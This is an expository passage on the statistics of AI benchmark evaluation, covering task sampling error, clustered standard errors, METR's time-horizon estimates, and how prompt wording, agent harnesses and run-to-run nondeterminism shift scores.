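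Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating these errors, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, this is valid for generalized accuracy but makes intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, because it counts differences between questions as error even when nobody means to generalize beyond those questions. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Results can therefore justify the claim that one model beats another on those questions without justifying the same claim about science questions in general.

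The report also tests a generalized linear mixed model. This kind of model expresses the log-odds of a correct answer in terms of the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a larger population. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the usual method gave the widest intervals. Averaging repeated attempts at each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The estimated scores were similar. NIST acknowledges that the mixed model needs more assumptions about the data, and that an evaluator can check only some of them. If the assumptions are wrong, the narrower interval overstates the precision of the estimate.

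The mixed model also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them, which helps an evaluator decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. A single attempt at a question therefore has about the same total variance on both, 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14. But the models answered each penguin question more consistently than each fallacy question, and their results varied more between penguin questions. New questions would therefore make the penguin score more precise, while repeating the old ones would add relatively little. Repeated attempts help more on Formal Fallacies.

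Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a new version with more chemistry would give the same models lower scores. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so balancing two versions of a benchmark by those labels would do little to make them equally hard for AI.

### What 92 comparisons can establish

Sampling error is easy to overlook when a benchmark is small and its result is interesting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognize good research on AI safety. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model on a five-point scale. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently rated one at least two points higher than the other, and a model has to choose the proposal that the researcher preferred. The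 best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

If the 92 pairs were an independent random sample, the standard error of the 60% would be

√(0.6 × 0.4/92) = 0.051

and the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%. That range reaches down to coin-flipping. Baig and colleagues make the same comparison from the other direction and mark the range in which a guesser would score 95% of the time. By the simple formula this is 39.8% to 60.2%, so Fable 5 is right at the edge, and the other 18 models are inside.

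The result is weaker still because it is the best of 19. If 19 systems guessed independently, at least one would get 55 or more of the 92 pairs right about half the time. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure somewhat. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved in a second format too, which is some evidence that it is doing more than guessing. But the order of the models below it, at 59%, 58% and 56%, means very little.

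The gap to the human experts looks more reliable. The human estimate is based on 85 pairs and has a margin of error of about nine points, so the 17-point gap has a margin of about 13 if the two errors are independent. The gap also depends on which pairs are in the benchmark, as the next part of this section explains.

The number of tasks that a given margin requires follows from the same formula. For a margin of w on either side of a score p, an evaluator needs

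n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/w)²

independent tasks. For a score of 60% and a margin of five points this is 369 pairs, four times as many as *TASTE* has. A margin of 2.5 points would take 1,476.

The benchmark also shows a clear interaction between model and task type. In 74 pairs the two proposals answer different research questions, and in 18 they answer the same one. When the models could see the questions, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs but only 31% of the 18. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, was right on 60% of the 74 and 67% of the 18. Across all these pairs the two models are almost level, at about 62% for Fable 5 and 61% for Haiku 4.5. With equal numbers of each kind, Haiku 4.5 would lead by 64% to 50%, and without the 18 same-question pairs, Fable 5 would lead by 69% to 60%. Eighteen pairs are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely, but Baig and colleagues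 offer a plausible explanation for it. Many models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the scoring instructions told them to disregard.

Some evaluations use far fewer tasks because each one takes so much computation. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended research problems to measure skill at designing experiments, and allowed a model up to 40 hours on an advanced AI chip for each problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computation, but the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it could be only slightly more efficient than the experts or more than four times as efficient. If most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, halving the interval's width on a logarithmic scale would take about 32 problems.

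### Why related tasks count for less than their number

All of these calculations assume that tasks are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may ask five questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage will get several wrong. Programming tasks may be variants of one template. Tasks that look unrelated may still depend on the same skill, such as writing database queries, so a system without that skill fails them all. In each case, another task from the same group adds less information than a task from outside it.

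The 92 pairs in *TASTE* overlap because they use only 50 proposals. Before Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear, one proposal was in 40 of 166 pairs. They set the limit at ten, but four proposals still appear ten times each and account for 40 of the 92 pairs. A model that overrates one of those four can get up to ten pairs wrong because of one mistake.

Leaving out the four common proposals changes the results considerably. On the 52 pairs without them, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 rose slightly, from 60% to 62%, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%. The experts' estimated accuracy fell from 77% to about 70%. That puts Fable 5 eight points behind the experts, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the finding that the best model trails the experts depends heavily on four proposals. When Baig and colleagues simulated different ways of removing the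 surplus pairs, the experts' estimated accuracy ranged from 70% to 82%. In a forum post about *TASTE*, the team gives 83% for a more conventional measure of agreement, which covers only 50 of the pairs.

The standard correction for groups of related tasks is the clustered standard error. For each group c, let D(c) be the number of correct answers minus the number expected at the system's overall rate. Then

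clustered standard error = √[D(1)² + D(2)² + …]/n

where n is still the total number of tasks. Errors that cancel within a group disappear from the sum, while errors in the same direction add up before squaring and so count for more.

Suppose a reading test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a system answers 70 of the 100 questions correctly. The system averages 3.5 correct answers per passage.

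| Correct answers on a passage | Number of passages | D | Contribution to the sum of D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | +1.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.5 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 2 | −3.5 | 24.5 |

The sum is 57, so the clustered standard error is √57/100, or 7.5 points. Treating the 100 questions as independent gives √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. Accounting for clustering therefore widens the 95% margin from ±9 to ±15 points, and the test is only as informative as one with 37 unrelated questions. The two passages the system got entirely wrong contribute more to the standard error than the ten it got entirely right.

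A rougher formula is often enough for planning. If groups have m tasks each and results within a group have correlation r, then n tasks are equivalent to n/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.4, 100 tasks are equivalent to 38 independent ones. Increasing the total to 200 tasks raises that to 43 if each group doubles in size, or to 77 if the number of groups doubles instead.

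Generalizability theory leads to the same advice for comparisons between systems. When tasks are nested in families, the system-by-task interaction splits in two, and the relative error variance becomes

σ²(δ) = σ²(sf)/n_f + σ²(st:f)/nₜ

Here σ²(sf) measures how much task families differ in which systems they favor. σ²(st:f) measures the same for tasks within a family, and also includes random variation between attempts. The number of families is n_f, and the total number of tasks is nₜ. Adding tasks to existing families reduces only the second term.

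These corrections require the evaluator to know which tasks belong together, and tasks that share a skill are usually not labeled as such. With only a few groups, the clustered standard error is very imprecise and tends to be too small. The formula also assumes that each task belongs to one group, but every pair in *TASTE* contains two proposals and so belongs to two overlapping groups. Accounting for that overlap requires a more complicated version of the formula. The interval from 50% to 70% ignores the overlap and is probably too narrow.

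### METR's time horizons

Task sampling matters a great deal for one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. METR, a research non-profit, times professional software engineers on a set of tasks, then finds the task length, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. METR first published its chart of time horizons in March 2025 and added new systems until May 2026. The chart shows exponential growth.

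Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data, which cover 26 systems and 228 tasks. METR usually had about four engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it lacked usable measurements and relied on an expert's value instead. For each system METR then fitted the curve

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

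where t is the human time. The horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero.

The 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. If the tasks in a family were completely interchangeable and all families were the same size, the correct intervals would be 1.7 times as wide as intervals that treat the tasks as independent. METR reduces the influence of large families by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task, rather than 16 times. Nguyen and Fithian point out that weighting tasks equally estimates performance on a randomly drawn task, while weighting families equally estimates performance on a randomly drawn family. METR's weights are a compromise between the two.

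METR's original analysis used a bootstrap to calculate intervals. METR repeatedly drew families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refitted the curve each time. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Nguyen and Fithian also use the family as the unit when they compare statistical models. They fit each model to about four fifths of the families and test its predictions on the rest, so that no model is tested on tasks closely related to those it was fitted to.

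Their most detailed model estimates each task's difficulty for AI as the sum of a smooth function of the time humans take, an effect shared by all tasks in the same family, and a deviation specific to the task. Human time predicts difficulty well over the full range of tasks, but much less well among tasks of similar length. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the system either always succeeds or always fails. That figure would be about 60% if human time alone determined a system's chance of success and attempts were independent. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ considerably in whether a given system can do them, so repeated attempts add little information and a new sample of tasks could change the estimated horizon.

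This variation between tasks matters even more for stricter thresholds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Jonas Moss that allows each task to be harder or easier than its length predicts. Moss found that the 80% time horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a typical task of a given length or to the average over all tasks of that length. Averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the success curve, which barely moves the point where the curve crosses 50% but moves the 80% point towards much shorter tasks. Anyone who quotes an 80% horizon needs to state which of the two they mean.

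In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A system that can do three-minute tasks can also do many 30-minute tasks, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. In calculating those intervals, METR allowed for a different draw of tasks but still assumed that difficulty rises equally with each doubling.

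The evidence for the new curves is good overall but weak for individual systems. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted unseen families better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. For most individual systems, though, the interval for the improvement includes zero. The new curves barely change the results for the strongest systems, because their horizons lie well beyond the flat region, where all the curves nearly coincide.

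Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis does not dispute the exponential trend in METR's chart. When they estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The chart therefore seems to be a good measure of relative success on these 228 tasks. The conversion into human time, which is the part most people quote, is less well supported.

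The main problem in measuring the newest systems is a shortage of informative tasks. In the models that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, a task that a system passes with probability P contributes P(1 − P) to the information about its ability. Two hundred tasks that the system passes 98% of the time contribute 3.9 in total, slightly less than 16 tasks that it passes half the time. The horizon of a leading system therefore depends mostly on the longest tasks in the suite. These take people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to add longer ones. Even if METR did, they see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising along the same line.

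## How much does a score depend on prompt wording and test setup?

Besides choosing tasks, evaluators word the instructions, lay out the answer options and, if the system is an agent, pick the program that runs the model and its tools. Most make each of these choices once and apply it to every task, so adding tasks does not average out its effect on the score.

### Equal shifts and changes of order

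Wording enters the error formulas the same way a judge does. If an evaluator rewrites the instructions and every system loses five points, the shift is part of the main effect of wording, σ²(w), and affects only absolute decisions. If system A loses eight points and system B loses two, A's lead over B shrinks by six. That unequal shift is part of the interaction, σ²(sw), which affects comparisons between systems as well as absolute decisions.

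In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded three benchmarks and tested 23 models on the old and new versions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 7.7 points on average but hardly changed the models' ranking. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. On AMEGA, a test of clinical reasoning, the average score fell by only 1.25 points out of 50, but the ranking changed more, with a τ of 0.89.

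The 11 models that originally scored above 75% on MMLU lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points each, so the rewording changed the gap between any two of them by at most 1.4 points. Even so, GPT-OSS-20b went from 0.7 points ahead of GPT-4.1-mini to 0.6 points behind. The high τ is also partly due to the wide range of original scores, from 13% to 86%, which left few pairs of models close enough to swap ranks.

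Some of the 7.7 points probably reflect harder questions. In one published example, rewording changed the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student might also get the reworded question wrong. Before measuring σ²(w), an evaluator has to decide which wordings still pose the same task. Messing requires all variants to keep the same content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

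### Why the estimates differ so much

Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr (2024) found that formatting details such as spacing and capital letters could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance in an MMLU average to prompt wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to half of a model's performance variance to it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a change in accuracy and the other two are shares of different variances.

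The 76 points are the gap between the best and worst formats, which tends to grow with the number of formats tried. If scores under different formats follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 2.1 standard deviations for four formats, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Messing's four wordings produced accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A hundred wordings with that standard deviation would span about 3.4 points, so the number of formats alone cannot explain a 76-point gap. The range matters if somebody can pick the highest-scoring format, but the standard deviation is more relevant to an evaluator who uses one ordinary format.

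A source's share of the variance depends on the total variance it is divided by. Messing's total is the error variance of an average over 200 questions, and about 80% of it comes from the choice of questions. At 85% accuracy, 200 questions give a 95% margin of about ±5 points, so a 1.4-point difference between wordings is small by comparison. With MMLU's full set of roughly 14,000 questions, the margin falls to ±0.6 points, which is smaller than the same 1.4-point difference.

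Romanou and colleagues instead divide up the variance in single answers, separately for each model:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly under every wording, and each of the other 40% under half of the wordings. Its average is 80% and its total variance is 0.16, of which 0.10, or 62%, is between wordings of the same question. If the changes on different questions are independent, gains on some offset losses on others, so the model's average over 1,000 questions varies between wordings by a standard deviation of only one point. The share of variance reported in *Brittlebench* can therefore be large even when the benchmark score barely changes. That share also includes chance variation between runs, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and they describe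 their figure as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

The effect on scores also depends on the kind of change. For each model and kind of change, Romanou and colleagues recorded the largest drop from the original score, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added material, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
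|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For three of these four models, an evaluator would conclude that wording is harmless after testing paraphrases but harmful after testing typos. The table also suggests that the models' age and size explain part of the conflict. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, lost 21.6 points to stray characters that barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, though typos hurt both models. Step-by-step reasoning only reduced Opus 4.5's average loss under the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

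Romanou and colleagues also report that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a single swap between neighbours, and with one run per version, some swaps would have happened by chance. The rank correlations, which are more informative, were 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for stray quotation marks and line breaks, which points to a substantial interaction between model and format.

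### When the scoring rule creates the sensitivity

Messing tried a fifth MMLU wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving a usable answer. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Many evaluations accept only answers in a set form, or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer. When an AI judge read the full replies instead, both scores and rankings were steadier across prompt templates. This is a good reason to distrust the most extreme spreads, but *JudgeSense* (2026) objects that the judge has a prompt too and calls for measuring its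 sensitivity as well. In Messing's safety ratings, the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, while the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%.

### A study with three families of prompts

The effect of a prompt can also depend on the material a model reads. For *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using three families of prompts. They compared each rating with an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and squared the difference to get an error. Their G study divides up the variance in these errors, so the shares it reports are not shares of the variance in benchmark scores.

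| Source of variation in the error | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2% | 0 to 58% |
| Model | 7% | 2 to 18% |
| Model × prompt | 2% | 0 to 4% |
| Model × prompt × transcript | 14% | 4 to 17% |
| Model × aspect × transcript | 19% | 5 to 23% |
| All four together, plus noise | 24% | 6 to 29% |

Changing the prompt had little effect on a model's average error, but it changed which lessons the model misjudged. A school that tested a new prompt on a handful of lessons could easily see an improvement that disappeared on the next handful. The estimate that prompts in general account for 2% of the variance is weak, because three prompt families provide only two independent comparisons. Its interval runs from no effect to more than half of the variance.

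### Harnesses for agents

An agent also needs a harness, or scaffold, which is the program that gives the model its system prompt and tools and feeds the results back to it. Averaged over models, the harness can have little effect on success. On 642 coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

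These are main effects, and a small main effect can hide a large interaction. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which covers seven models in three harnesses, the same harness helped some models and hurt others. In a milder example from *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tied at 75.5% in a shared harness but scored 73.6% and 69.8% in their own developers' harnesses. With 53 tasks, that gap is two tasks, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard but too few to show a real difference.

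Better models may gain less from a harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the harness SWE-agent beat a minimal alternative by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 4.1 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. But the trend is not dependable. Scores for the still newer Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier version of SWE-bench Pro range from 45.9% in a standardized harness to 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

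As with answer formats, some large differences in score come from faulty connections between the harness and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Messing directly estimated the interaction between model and harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using 17 models and six harnesses. The interaction's standard deviation was 3.5 points. If an evaluator tests every model in one harness and wants the result to hold for other harnesses, the minimum detectable difference is at least 1.96 × √2 × 3.5, or 9.7 points, however many tasks are used. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs, separate four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, while Messing's intervals separate none. A company that will use only one harness can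 ignore this 9.7-point minimum because it doesn't need the result to hold for others.

### Safety scores under four scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied the full theory to test setup. The six models were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered the same questions in four configurations:

- **Direct:** the model receives the question and answers it.
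- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the draft answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and then combines the results.

The four benchmarks were BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones) and a test of sycophancy (echoing the user's opinions). After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. The share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct prompting, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce.

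| Source | Share of variance in single answers |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

Again, the scaffold has a small average effect but large effects in opposite directions on some models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

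Map-reduce lowered scores partly because splitting up a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options, so the calls that worked on the parts didn't include them. In a follow-up on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras put the options back. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The sycophancy score was 33.7% in multiple choice and 53.3% in open-ended form, and a different model came first in each. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, while Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. The multiple-choice answers were scored with an answer key and the open-ended answers by an AI judge, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring.

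Faulty scoring alone can produce gaps this large. In a side test, Gringras found a 48-point difference between two agent frameworks on factual questions. One framework tended to begin replies with "I can determine that…", and the scoring code counted the "I" as answer option I. Correcting the code reduced the gap to 15 points.

### Why five models cannot settle the coefficient

Gringras then asked whether a model's overall safety standing would generalize to other scaffolds and benchmarks, treating both as random. Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy data, which left five models and 80 average scores. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251. The estimated variance between models was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the coefficient implies an error variance of about 0.0021. The overall averages of two models would have to differ by nearly 13 points to exceed measurement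 error.

The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the variance in this analysis, compared with 1.9% in the table above. The share is larger here because each score averages hundreds of answers, which removes most of the remainder that made up 77.6% in the table, and because the total evidently excludes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Adding benchmarks helps most, since this interaction is the main source of error. Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 for 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. If nearly all the error shrinks as benchmarks are added, reaching 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks.

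Those projections assume that 0.251 is roughly right, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879. With only five models, even perfect measurement of each would leave an interval for the variance between models that runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it, assuming a normal distribution. The estimate also depends heavily on Opus 4.6, which gave safe answers 80.5% of the time over all configurations, while the other four models did so between 66.8% and 70.5% of the time. Gringras calculated the 95% interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random with replacement from the original five. About a third of such draws leave out Opus 4.6 and so contain little variation between models. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 as the main model for building the evaluation software, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

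The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, falls to zero if Gringras keeps the excluded records, and is 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini 3 Pro. All three intervals start at zero and extend to at least 0.75. Gringras concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether to deploy a model. That caution is reasonable, but the data do not establish whether the composite is reliable. Establishing that would take many more models, and extra questions for the same five would barely help.

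The answer also depends on which benchmarks the results are meant to generalize to. If only these four safety properties matter, the benchmarks can be treated as fixed, and a rough calculation from Gringras's figures gives a coefficient between 0.7 and 0.9, though still for only five models.

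## How much does a score change from run to run and from date to date?

Repeating a whole evaluation with the same tasks, prompt and harness usually produces a different score. This variation belongs to the occasion facet, which covers several kinds of change.

| What the evaluator repeats | What can change the score |
|---|---|
| The judging of old answers | The judge's inconsistency |
| The answering, under identical settings | Luck in how the system tackles each task |
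| The answering, on another server or with another compute allowance | Rounding, time limits and memory limits |
| The evaluation, at a later date | Unannounced changes by the provider, and changes in the websites or software that the tasks use |
| The evaluation, after a model update | The system itself |

Repeating an evaluation captures only the effects of conditions that vary between repetitions. For example, collecting fifty answers in one afternoon doesn't measure how much the score would change by next month.

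### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run should be the same.

Hosted models' outputs still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) attributes this mainly to changes in server load, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with the load. The batch size partly determines the order in which the software adds numbers, and because computers round the result of each addition, a different order can give a slightly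 different total.

If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, according to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026). The replies first diverged at around the 103rd token. Software that always adds numbers in the same order prevents this, but only the server's operator can install it.

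A small difference in an agent's wording can change what it does next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a task from Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, it then searched only the file it assumed was the right one, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

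### Ten runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such differences affect a benchmark score. They used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems and checks each solution with automated tests. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures into 12 configurations and ran each on the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average percentage solved, followed by the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

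| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

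Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs for any of the six agents, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. As with prompt formats, this gap grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation (median 1.5 points) is better for planning.

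To detect a true difference Δ between two agents whose scores have a run-to-run standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

runs. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a two-point difference takes about nine runs per agent and a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempts at tasks. At the smallest standard deviation they observed, 0.7, eight runs would be enough for one point. At the largest, 1.8, it would take 51.

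Few leaderboards can separate their top entries by this standard. On *SaaS-Bench*, a set of 106 office tasks in web applications, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report scores of 43.9, 43.8 and 43.2 for the top three systems. Counting the best of three attempts at each task raised the scores of four models by roughly eight points. If scores on repeated attempts at a task are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical task's score has a standard deviation of about nine points. Averaging over 106 tasks reduces the standard deviation to roughly 0.9 points for one system's score and 1.3 points for the gap between two systems, which is more than the 0.7 points between first and third place.

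### What more runs cannot remove

The formula for the number of runs treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Anyone who wants to know how well an agent solves software problems in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the tasks are an independent random sample, a single run has a total standard error of

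√(0.344 × 0.656/500) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

Variances add, so the choice of tasks contributes √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points. Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part.

| Runs | 95% margin from runs alone | 95% margin from runs and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 36 | ±0.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.9 points |

After ten runs, an error bar based only on variation between runs is less than a third as wide as it should be for a claim about software problems in general. Halving the width of the correct error bar would take 2,000 tasks.

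The task error of 1.5 points is a rough estimate, because ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The true run-to-run standard deviation could be as low as 1.0, which would make the task error 1.9. For a more precise estimate, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance of the repeated attempts at each task and averaging it over the tasks. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the usual estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task estimate.

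### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Wang splits the total variance of a score into task noise and answer noise, which the paper calls data noise and prediction noise. For a single system, this is the same split that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. For the gap between systems A and B on n shared tasks, it becomes

error variance of the gap = [variance between tasks in the expected gap + A's average answer variance + B's average answer variance]/n

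A paired comparison, which compares two systems task by task, removes much of the task noise because the difficulty they share cancels out. It removes none of the answer noise, since system A's luck on a task is independent of system B's.

In more than 100,000 comparisons between models, Wang found that noise from sampling answers was usually larger than noise from sampling tasks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with around 1,000 answers sampled per problem, the standard error from tasks was typically less than half the standard error from answers. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint and differed only in later training. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would let an evaluator detect a difference about a quarter as large as with one answer per task.

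The balance between answer noise and task noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and task noise at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Wang therefore gives a rule of thumb for evaluations with one answer per task. The standard error of the gap between two systems is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is either system's accuracy and n is the number of tasks. For two agents near 34% on 500 tasks, this is 2.1 points, so a single-run comparison can detect only gaps of more than about four points.

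Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for two models that solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the differences in difficulty between problems, and pairing scores by problem doesn't remove the random variation between runs, so neither helps much alone. An evaluator who does both can detect gaps about three to five times smaller on the same 164 problems.

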